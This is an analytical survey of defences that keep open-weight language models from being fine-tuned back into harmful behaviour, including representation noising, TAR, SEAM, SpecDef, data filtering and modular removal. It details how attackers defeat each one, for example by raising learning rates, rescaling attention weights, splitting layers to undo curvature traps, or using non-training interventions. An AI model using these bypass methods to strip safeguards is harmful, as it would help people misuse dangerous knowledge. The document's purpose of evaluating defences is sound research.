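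### Replacing harmful activations with noise

Representation noising also works on activations, but it was designed from the start to resist fine-tuning. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker has the weights and a dataset of harmful questions and answers, and can train the model on that dataset without interference. They count a defence as successful if the attacker would need more training updates than they have the resources to run. They add that the model should keep its ordinary abilities, that honest users should still be able to fine-tune it, and that the defence should hold against harmful examples that were not used to build it.

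The objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} \;+\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} \;-\; \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on harmless text. The last term has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less likely. The middle term measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, and training reduces that distance at every layer. If the activations at some layer were noise, they would carry no information about the request, and no later layer could recover that information.

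The noise term was essential. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by training it on up to 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With only the first and last terms, and no noise term, scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, while the full method kept them between 0.08 and 0.13. Additional refusal training gave no protection.

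They explain the difference by "depth", meaning here the number of layers the defence changes rather than the number of tokens a refusal covers. Without the noise term, training mostly changed the last layers. To test this explanation, they repeated the full training with some layers frozen. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference, but freezing the first ten removed the protection entirely, and the harmfulness score after the weakest attack went back up to 0.73.

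The defence had little effect on ordinary use. No benchmark score fell by more than two points, and the defended model learned harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. The main practical drawback is that the method needs both safe and unsafe answers to the same requests. Harmless fine-tuning may also weaken the defence. After the model was trained on one of the harmless tasks, the weakest attack brought the score to 0.27.

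A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), classes representation noising as a defence that eliminates harmful information rather than one that maintains safe-looking answers. The method has that aim, but some of the information probably survives in a form that the training examples don't reach. Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates and more data can defeat the method, and that attacking with a different set of harmful questions can be enough. If the knowledge were gone, a new set of questions should not bring it back so easily.

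### Simulating the attack during training

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the developer's own training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can change the weights in any way but has a limited budget, such as 1,000 to 5,000 updates. They exclude attackers willing to spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, because those attackers could instead train a model without safeguards.

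TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. Each round of training then copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 updates, as an attacker would. At several points along the way, the software measures how well the safeguard is holding up in the copy. It uses those measurements to adjust the original weights, so that the same attack would achieve less next time. In symbols, with $a(\theta)$ for the weights after an attack $a$ drawn from a set $A$ of simulated attacks, the objective is

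$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the average damage that the attacks do to the safeguard. The second is the loss on harmless text plus a penalty for shifting the model's activations on that text. To calculate the correction exactly, a developer would have to work out how a small change in the original weights would alter all 64 of the attacker's updates. That takes too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction it calculates at the attacked weights directly to the original ones.

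Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR works much better when it measures damage by the attacked model's entropy than by the attacker's loss. When they maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it spike during the attacker's first few updates, but the loss then fell and the attack continued as usual. Maximising entropy, which is highest when the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

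The method requires a lot of compute. For dangerous knowledge, training ran for 750 rounds of 64 simulated updates each, or 48,000 in total, and needed eight high-end GPUs for a model of 8 billion parameters. The method also reduced accuracy on unrelated exam subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

In return, TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 updates long. Accuracy after the attacks averaged 35.2%, compared with more than 61% for each of four other methods. Developers can trade some of this protection for utility by lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$. With a lower value, accuracy on the unrelated subjects was 62.5% instead of 54.7%, but biosecurity accuracy after attacks rose to 39.9%.

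Refusals were harder to protect. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model and 84.8% for a circuit-broken model. TAR also lowered the conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3, a large loss of utility for a safeguard that still failed more often than not.

In one experiment, TAR's protection depended closely on which attacks its training simulated. An early version failed against attackers who fine-tuned first on harmless data and then on biosecurity texts, which brought the WMDP score back to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to the training, the longer attack reached only 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but it is equally evidence that unanticipated weaknesses remain. The finished model was still more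 vulnerable to some LoRA attacks and to some learning rates missing from its training.

The abstract of an early version of the paper claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps. Outside researchers then retested the method and found that the result at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks used only orderings already used in the model's training. After they corrected this, the protection was consistent for 500 steps and varied after that. The version for ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

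Honest users can still fine-tune a TAR model. Two passes over economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and barely changed its biosecurity score. But users have to keep hazardous material out of their data, because training on it damages the model's general performance.

### Making harmful training damage the model

Tamirisa and colleagues regard that damage as a side effect, but it is the goal of SEAM, the method Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) present in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. Wang and colleagues argue that other defences make harmful fine-tuning harder but still let it work in the end, and they wanted a model that would become useless if anyone trained it on harmful data. They assume the attacker has the weights and can freely choose the learning rate, the optimiser and the amount of data.

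A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient for harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient for harmless ones. An attacker's update with step size $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta - \eta g_a$. For a small step, the loss on harmless text changes by about

$$-\eta \, g_a \cdot g_b.$$

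If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the loss on harmless text rises. Each step towards harmful answers is then also a step away from general competence. SEAM trains the model towards this state by minimising

$$-\log \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y^-) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y^+) + \beta \, \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\| \, \|g_b\|}.$$

The last term is the trap. The first makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more updates to reach the goal and the trap's damage has time to build up. The middle term teaches refusals and keeps the training stable. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the model's general ability dropped to nearly the level of guessing. When they left out the trap instead, attackers could retrain the model without any loss of general ability.

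Training on the angle between two gradients would normally require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a model with billions of weights. SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at two nearly identical settings of the weights. This roughly tripled the training time, though one rival method took even longer. SEAM had little effect on ordinary use. The average score on four general benchmarks fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and fine-tuning on harmless tasks gave similar results with and without SEAM.

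Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples at a range of learning rates. The attacks had little effect at low rates. At the highest rate, the model stopped giving informative answers and its general score fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some tests. They count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score passes 10% while the general score stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main tests met both conditions.

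In a separate test, one attack pushed the harmfulness score just over the threshold while leaving the model's general abilities nearly intact. SEAM's training had covered half of the dataset's categories of harm, and the attack used the other half. At the lowest learning rate, the harmfulness score reached 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model, and the general score was 49.7%. The same attack destroyed the model at higher learning rates, so an attacker would do better to use a low one. Wang and colleagues tried a few attacks meant to avoid triggering this collapse, but they leave to future work attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's other skills. They have not tested SEAM on very large models.

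### Why resistance may hold at only one step size

Learning rates have come up with three of these methods, and a small calculation shows why they matter so much. Suppose that an attacker has to correct a single weight, whose distance from the best value is the error $e$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}ce^2$, where the curvature $c$ describes how sharply the loss bends. Its gradient is $ce$, so an update with step size $\eta$ turns the error into

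$$e - \eta c e = (1 - \eta c)\,e.$$

With a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update leaves 90% of the error, and 22 updates cut it to a tenth. A defence could flatten the loss by lowering the curvature to 0.01.

| Curvature | Step size | Share of the error left after one update | Updates needed to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 2,302 |
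| 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 22 |

The defence makes the attack about a hundred times slower at the original step size, but it leaves everything the attacker needs intact, so making the step a hundred times larger cancels the slowdown. A developer who tests only the original step size will miss this, even though step size is among the first settings that anyone training a model adjusts.

Real models have billions of weights and far less regular losses, but TAR behaves somewhat like this. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a TAR-protected Llama model on dangerous biology. At a learning rate of one millionth, its WMDP score was still only about 31% after 510 updates. At five millionths it passed 60% after about 126 updates, and at ten millionths after about 66. At the highest rate, an undefended model needed about 20 updates,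 so TAR slowed the attacker by a factor of only about three.

### The limits of slowing an attacker down

The lead developer of representation noising is also the first author of the 2026 paper, which goes on to ask whether any defence that works by slowing the attacker's training can be secure. Rosati and colleagues start from a classical result. For a smooth loss with a single valley, the best method that uses only gradients comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss after about

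$$\sqrt{\frac{2Ld^2}{\varepsilon}}$$

updates, where $d$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and $L$ is a bound on the curvature. A developer controls only the starting weights. Increasing $d$ doesn't help much, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and methods that tried to increase it have failed. A developer could also look for weights from which training gets stuck in a bad local minimum, but such places are rare in large networks, infeasible to find, and easy to escape with a little randomness. That leaves the curvature.

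Lowering the curvature fails for the reason given in the example, but raising it is more promising. Suppose the loss also has a second direction, with a curvature of 10,000. The error in that direction grows with every update and wrecks the model unless the step size is below 0.0002. At a step size of 0.0001, the attacker needs 23,025 updates to make the same progress in the original direction that used to take 22.

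Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. A weight matrix stretches activations by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a huge factor, then inserts an extra layer that shrinks the result by the same factor. The model's answers stay the same, but the loss becomes extremely steep. Applying this to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a factor of 10,000, attempts to make the model relearn dangerous biology broke it at all five learning rates. Optimisers that adapt to curvature also failed once the factor was high enough.

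Rosati and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of SpecDef. It blocks harmless as well as harmful fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to publish weights. An attacker who notices the extra layers can also merge them with adjacent layers and recover the original matrices.

A developer might hide the change better, so the researchers also proved two more general results. Under standard assumptions about the network and its inputs, a developer can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's behaviour unchanged only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker can always undo such a change by making the model larger. If $M$ is the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers, adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers reduces it to $M^{1/k}$. The attacker splits one large stretch into several smaller ones, so that a factor of a million, for example, becomes three factors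 of 100.

The attacker's work increases slowly as the factor grows. When SpecDef protected a single layer of the Llama model, an attacker could defeat a factor of a million by adding two layers and a factor of a billion by adding three. Protecting every layer works better. In a small model of 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger to defeat a factor of 100,000, and about ten times larger to defeat a factor of 10 million. Even then, each update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

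Rosati and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind can offer safety but not security. They use "safety" to mean protection when nobody is trying to break the safeguard, for example against accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning. Slower training may also deter attackers with little skill or money. It won't stop a well-funded group, and the proof implies that a larger factor or a cleverer way of steepening the loss won't either. The result doesn't rule out defences that do something other than slow training down.

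An attacker may not need to train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simpler interventions, without fine-tuning, raised attack success rates on models protected with TAR and SEAM from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They also designed extra training that lowered these rates by 10% to 20%.

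## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous texts before training begins. The defences described so far instead make dangerous knowledge harder to reach in a model that already has it.

### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

Refusing is a habit that applies to many questions at once, so training a model on a small set of examples can undo it even for questions the examples never mention. But a model has to learn facts more or less one at a time. Training it on the incubation period of one virus won't teach it the incubation period of another. An attacker who wants to add the missing knowledge therefore needs a large collection of accurate texts on the subject and the computing power to train on them.

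This argument has a gap. A model that knows ordinary biology already has most of the vocabulary and concepts of dangerous biology, so it may learn the missing facts quickly, though only experiments can show how quickly.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

Much of the later research builds on experiments by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They wanted to keep a model from learning the kind of biology that WMDP tests, which is a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Their full training-data filter has two stages.

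The first filter is a list of keywords that Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model, extracted from 24,453 scientific documents collected for the WMDP benchmark. Software searched every training document for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of pretraining documents passed, and the search took very little compute.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads each document that the keyword search flagged and estimates whether it is really hazardous, since a school biology lesson may also mention pathogens. Because the classifier reads only the flagged documents, it used just 0.83% as much computation as training the main language model. Filtering the whole dataset took a day and a half on 80 high-end GPUs.

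O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for a final training phase with more educational and specialist text. The weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

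Such a filter removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Deep Ignorance classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and expect better classifiers to remove less harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in the final phase, and repeated a little of the filtered data to reach the same total. To save money, they trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so these models are weaker than other open-weight models of their size. The models were also not trained as chatbots.

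### Separating knowledge from good guessing

Random guessing scores about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model could therefore do well on the test with hardly any knowledge of biology.

They made two corrected versions. For the first, they gave three other language models the possible answers without the questions and removed every question that all three still got right, which left 868. The second version has 1,076 questions. It gives the model each question without the choices, and the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusting for length. This prevents the model from comparing the choices and picking the one that looks most like a correct answer.

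The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but slightly above models protected by circuit breaking. Neither defence had much effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. These results, from before any tampering, would have given a developer little reason to prefer the more expensive method.

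### What ten thousand training steps restored

The two methods gave different results under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the documents that had supplied the keywords, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They ran this attack four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected by circuit breaking, either alone or combined with latent adversarial training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the improvement was more than tenfold, since earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps.

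A second experiment, which fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles instead of hazardous biology, gives clearer evidence of which models already had the knowledge. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General articles are unlikely to have taught a model the answers to specialist questions, so the circuit-broken model must already have had most of the knowledge. Honest users who fine-tune a model are therefore less likely to accidentally undo filtering than circuit breaking.

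The filtered models did worse against one attack that perturbs activations. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a perturbation that improved the answers to 32 practice questions, and it raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. The same attack failed when the models couldn't see the choices. The researchers suspect it had made the models better at guessing.

The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the final training phase. This slowed later attacks slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The models may have learned enough about the style of the subject from the false documents to guess better.

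O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run several thousand. They think good data will be harder to get. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Their own attack used a ready-made collection, so it doesn't include this cost. It also leaves out the easier option of giving the model the missing information in the prompt.

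### Retraining speed depends on how the weights are written

In October 2026, Rosati, the lead developer of representation noising, challenged the Deep Ignorance result with Carbo and other colleagues. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* showed that the same model can be faster or slower to retrain depending on how its weights are written down.

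The trick uses attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. One matrix of weights, $W_Q$, turns a token into a list of numbers called a query, and another, $W_K$, turns a token into a list called a key. The model uses queries and keys only through their product, so multiplying $W_Q$ by a number $\alpha$ and dividing $W_K$ by $\alpha$ leaves every output unchanged.

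Training does change. Take one query weight $w$ with gradient $g$. If the model stores it as $\alpha w$, the gradient for the stored number is $g/\alpha$, and an update with step size $\eta$ changes that number by $\eta g/\alpha$. In terms of the original weight, the change is

$$\frac{\eta g}{\alpha^2}.$$

The same calculation for a key weight gives $\alpha^2 \eta g$. With $\alpha = 8$, the query weights learn 64 times more slowly than before and the key weights 64 times faster. Whether this helps an attacker depends on the model.

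Rosati and colleagues applied this to the strongly filtered and unfiltered Deep Ignorance models. They trained each on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates and held back another 100 for testing. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
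| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 (unchanged) | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

With rescaling, the filtered model did as well on the training questions as the unfiltered one. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the filtered one. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the Deep Ignorance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization" and that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

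Their data do not support a conclusion that strong. The models matched on questions they had just trained on, where a model can score well by memorising answers. On the held-out questions, the filtered model still trailed, 54.0% to 60.0%. Rescaling closed about 60% of the original 14.7-point gap. The remaining gap is six questions out of 100, which could easily be chance, so the experiment can't establish whether the models differ.

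The comparison also favours the filtered model because Rosati and colleagues sped up its training with $\alpha = 8$ but did not try that setting on the unfiltered model. An attacker would look for the best setting for each model, and the unfiltered one might then pull ahead again.

Guessing is another problem, because the experiment used the full set of 1,273 questions without the Deep Ignorance corrections. The unchanged filtered model's held-out score of 45.3% is almost exactly what a model would get by always choosing the longest answer. Some of the improvement in all four rows may come from learning how the test works. Rosati and colleagues also did not repeat the attack that used 10,000 steps on scientific text, which is very different from 293 updates on questions and answers.

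They do show, more narrowly, that the measured resistance may depend on the attacker's training settings, as with TAR. With the plain gradient descent used here, an attacker could get the same effect as rescaling the weights by giving the query and key weights separate learning rates.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an absence of information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. In their example, a model outputs $ax$, where $x$ is 1 or −1 and the right answer is $x$. At $a = 0$ the output is always zero, so it carries no information about the answer. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, and one update with step size 1 takes $a$ from 0 to 1, after which every answer is right. However, this task consists of a single rule, while a specialist subject contains thousands of separate facts, and the proof does not imply that a model could learn those in one step.

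The paper's discussion is milder than its introduction and describes the result as a limit on certification, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly.

### Other measurements of how long filtering lasts

Other researchers have tested filtering on smaller models, usually with a harmless subject in place of a dangerous one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered out medicine while trying to preserve biology. It filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few revealing sentences. For example, the paper mentions that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages.

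The stricter version of the method replaces each medical token with a placeholder and doesn't train the model to predict it. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. The token-filtered model scored close to random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

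These factors describe how little medicine the model knows at release, and they can mislead readers about how hard it is to teach the model medicine. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained similar models, fine-tuned them on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, and counted the tokens each model needed to predict PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. With document filtering alone, a model with about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens, far fewer than the 305 million in the Deep Ignorance attack. Token filtering raised the number only to 0.23 million.

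Shilov and colleagues got a very different result when they filtered biology out of the Wikipedia text used to train a model of 254 million parameters. The filtered model needed between 85 million and 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered one. Much of the difference is probably due to the unfiltered models used for comparison. In the PubMed experiment, the unfiltered model had not been fine-tuned on medical papers, so the filtered one could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on the same kind of text. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the most efficient learning rate for each attack.

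The number of tokens or steps an attack needed means little without the test used to decide when it had succeeded. For deciding whether to release a model, its accuracy on questions that require specialist facts is more relevant than its ability to predict specialist prose.

To slow relearning further, Glarou and Jaggi filter the data and then use some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training updates, their method makes one update that raises the loss on medical text. In the billion-parameter model, this increased the tokens needed for relearning from 0.10 million to 2.09 million (about 20 times as many). In their smallest model, the advantage was only threefold. An unlearning method applied after pretraining, with the same amount of medical text, reached only 0.15 million tokens.

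Suppression somewhat reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep, but much less than its knowledge of medicine. The researchers describe even the larger budget of 2.09 million tokens as small, since it is 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. They have not tested the method on hazardous knowledge or on models as large as those that companies release.

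### What OpenAI's smaller cut achieved

Few developers have published evidence on how filtering affected a widely used model. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss in its fine-tuning study. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused the hazardous-material filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about equally well on general tests and whose training data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both models on the same data to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the scores. If the missing data mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability predicted. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and added that an attacker might likewise gain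 little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer deletes each one with a probability of one half, the chance that all ten disappear is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

Most facts will still appear in the training data, but less often. OpenAI measured only the effect of training on less biology, so the comparison doesn't show how well the hazard filters work. It does show that a developer's claim to have "filtered" the data is uninformative unless the developer also reports what share it removed and tests what knowledge the model retains.

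### Facts, habits and general skills

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in a small, recognisable part of the data. Specialist facts about pathogens fit this description fairly well, and parts of chemistry and nuclear physics may too. Even here, filtering makes the model less useful to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers, who need much of the same biology.

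Harmful behaviour is harder to filter out than dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compare their work with safety pretraining, in which developers shape the pretraining data to teach the model better behaviour from the start. Maini and colleagues, who developed one version of it in 2025, found that after safety training, models whose data had been filtered for toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of these models, they found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning, and that prompts containing many examples of bad answers still worked.

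They suggest that the difference depends on whether a task requires rare facts. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't, so a model can learn to do either from almost any data. It may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. However, a model can't use general text to reconstruct how to culture a particular pathogen. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

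Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though medicine had been filtered out of their training data. This suggests that a developer who filters out dangerous facts can still add refusal training, at least in a small model and for a subject with clear boundaries.

Filtering probably can't remove general skills. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same ability as writing or repairing one, so a developer who removed enough code from the training data to prevent a model from finding flaws would also lose its ability to write and repair programs. A filter could remove specialist texts on hacking, but a model that programs well might work out much of their content. It could also get better at hacking by practicing on exercises. Filtering could be less effective in biology too, if a model reasons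 well enough to infer missing facts from the ones it has. The Deep Ignorance models are too weak to show whether that happens.

### Putting the knowledge in parts that can be removed

Another practical drawback of filtering is that it withholds the knowledge from everyone. A developer who wants to offer a model with full biology knowledge to vetted laboratories and a restricted model to everyone else has to pretrain two models. Several groups have tried to avoid this by training one model whose dangerous knowledge sits in particular parameters, which the developer deletes before publishing the weights.

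Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of each layer's parameters for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as about that subject, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label updates all the parameters as usual.

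Because of the third rule, wrong labels do less harm with this method than with filtering. When a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it in full. With this method, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mostly changed the reserved parameters, presumably because those parameters were already handling the subject. They tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing Spanish. As they hid more of the Spanish labels, the model's Spanish recovered more slowly than it did with filtering.

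In the Wikipedia experiment, after the reserved parameters were removed, an attacker had to train the model on 92 million tokens to restore its biology knowledge, the same number as with the stricter filter. With a standard unlearning method, the attacker needed only 13 million. Training with reserved parameters took about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer and trains each module mainly on one subject. A layer's output is

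$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the general part, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is present and 0 if the developer has removed it. With four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one training run can replace five filtered ones.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removing a module gave nearly the same result as never training on its subject, and the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew. The removal also withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. However, their attacker had only about half a million tokens of training data, and they expect that more would partly restore the removed knowledge. The experiment also doesn't settle whether developers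 can remove general skills. The cybersecurity module trained on research papers, and the core model trained on every programming language in the collection except Lisp. The results show that a developer can remove a rare language, which is much easier than removing the ability to program.

Both methods require pretraining a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move dangerous knowledge within existing models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The Qwen3.5 model they tested has 256 experts in each layer and sends each token to eight of them.

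The REX method finds the eight experts in each layer that the model uses most for hazardous text compared with general text. It copies them and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text changes only the copies and general text changes only the original experts, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the experts trained on it. The developer then deletes the copies. A final round of unlearning scrambles the activations that hazardous text still produces in the remaining model.

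The table follows the Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| After deleting the copied experts | 62.9% |
| After the final unlearning | 32.4% |
| Fine-tuned by the developer before deletion | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned by a user after deletion | 63.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% result. They got it by putting the copied experts back, fine-tuning the whole model on ordinary instructions and then deleting the experts again, which removed much of the biology the model had relearned in fine-tuning. This procedure is useful for a developer who wants to finish training a model before release.

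Someone who downloads the model doesn't get the copied experts, so the last row is the relevant one for open weights. Fine-tuning the stripped model directly raised its accuracy to 63.0%, almost the same as before the final unlearning. The training data were ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed, which can't have taught the model much biology, so most of the recovered knowledge must have remained in the original experts and the parameters they share. REX still did better than unlearning alone, where the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 44.1% to 78.3%. But REX moved only part of the knowledge into the copied experts, and an attacker with biology texts would probably recover more.

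## Combining safeguards, and which of them survive publication

Most of the safeguards described so far failed against at least one attack. Companies that run their own models have the same problem, so they combine several safeguards so that one can stop a request that another misses. Publishing the weights releases only the safeguards that are part of them, and leaves out those that exist only on the company's servers.

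### The layers around a hosted model

Anthropic names four kinds of protection against hacking with Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from 2026: classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. The classifiers are separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block dangerous uses. Anthropic trains them to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. They are meant to block everything in the most dangerous category, which includes writing ransomware, and nothing in the safest, which includes debugging and installing security updates.

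The two categories in between cover work that both attackers and defenders do. Penetration testers, for instance, break into computer systems with the owners' permission and need much the same help as criminals, so it may not be possible to tell from a request who is asking or whether they have permission. Anthropic expects to block the riskier category until it can better limit access to people it trusts. It also blocks many requests in the less risky category, as what it calls a safety margin. With a wider margin, Anthropic blocks more harmful requests but also turns away more honest users, and it set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

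These choices all assume that the company runs the model. The table shows what becomes of each layer when the user does.

| Layer | What it does on a hosted service | What is left when the user runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Blocks harmful requests before the model answers | Nothing, unless the user chooses to run a filter |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline | Still works until someone removes it |
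| Output filter | Blocks harmful answers | Nothing, unless the user chooses to run a filter |
| Account monitoring | Finds misuse across a customer's requests, so that the provider can ban the customer | Nothing, because the developer sees no requests |
| Access limits | Reserve risky abilities for approved customers | Nothing, once anyone can download the model |
| Patches | Correct a weakness for every user at once | Protection only for people who install the new version |

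Filters still have some use after publication. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all released filter models to accompany their open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute says such tools help prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated users, and that other companies can build them into products. For example, a hospital that offers patients a chatbot has good reason to leave the filter on.

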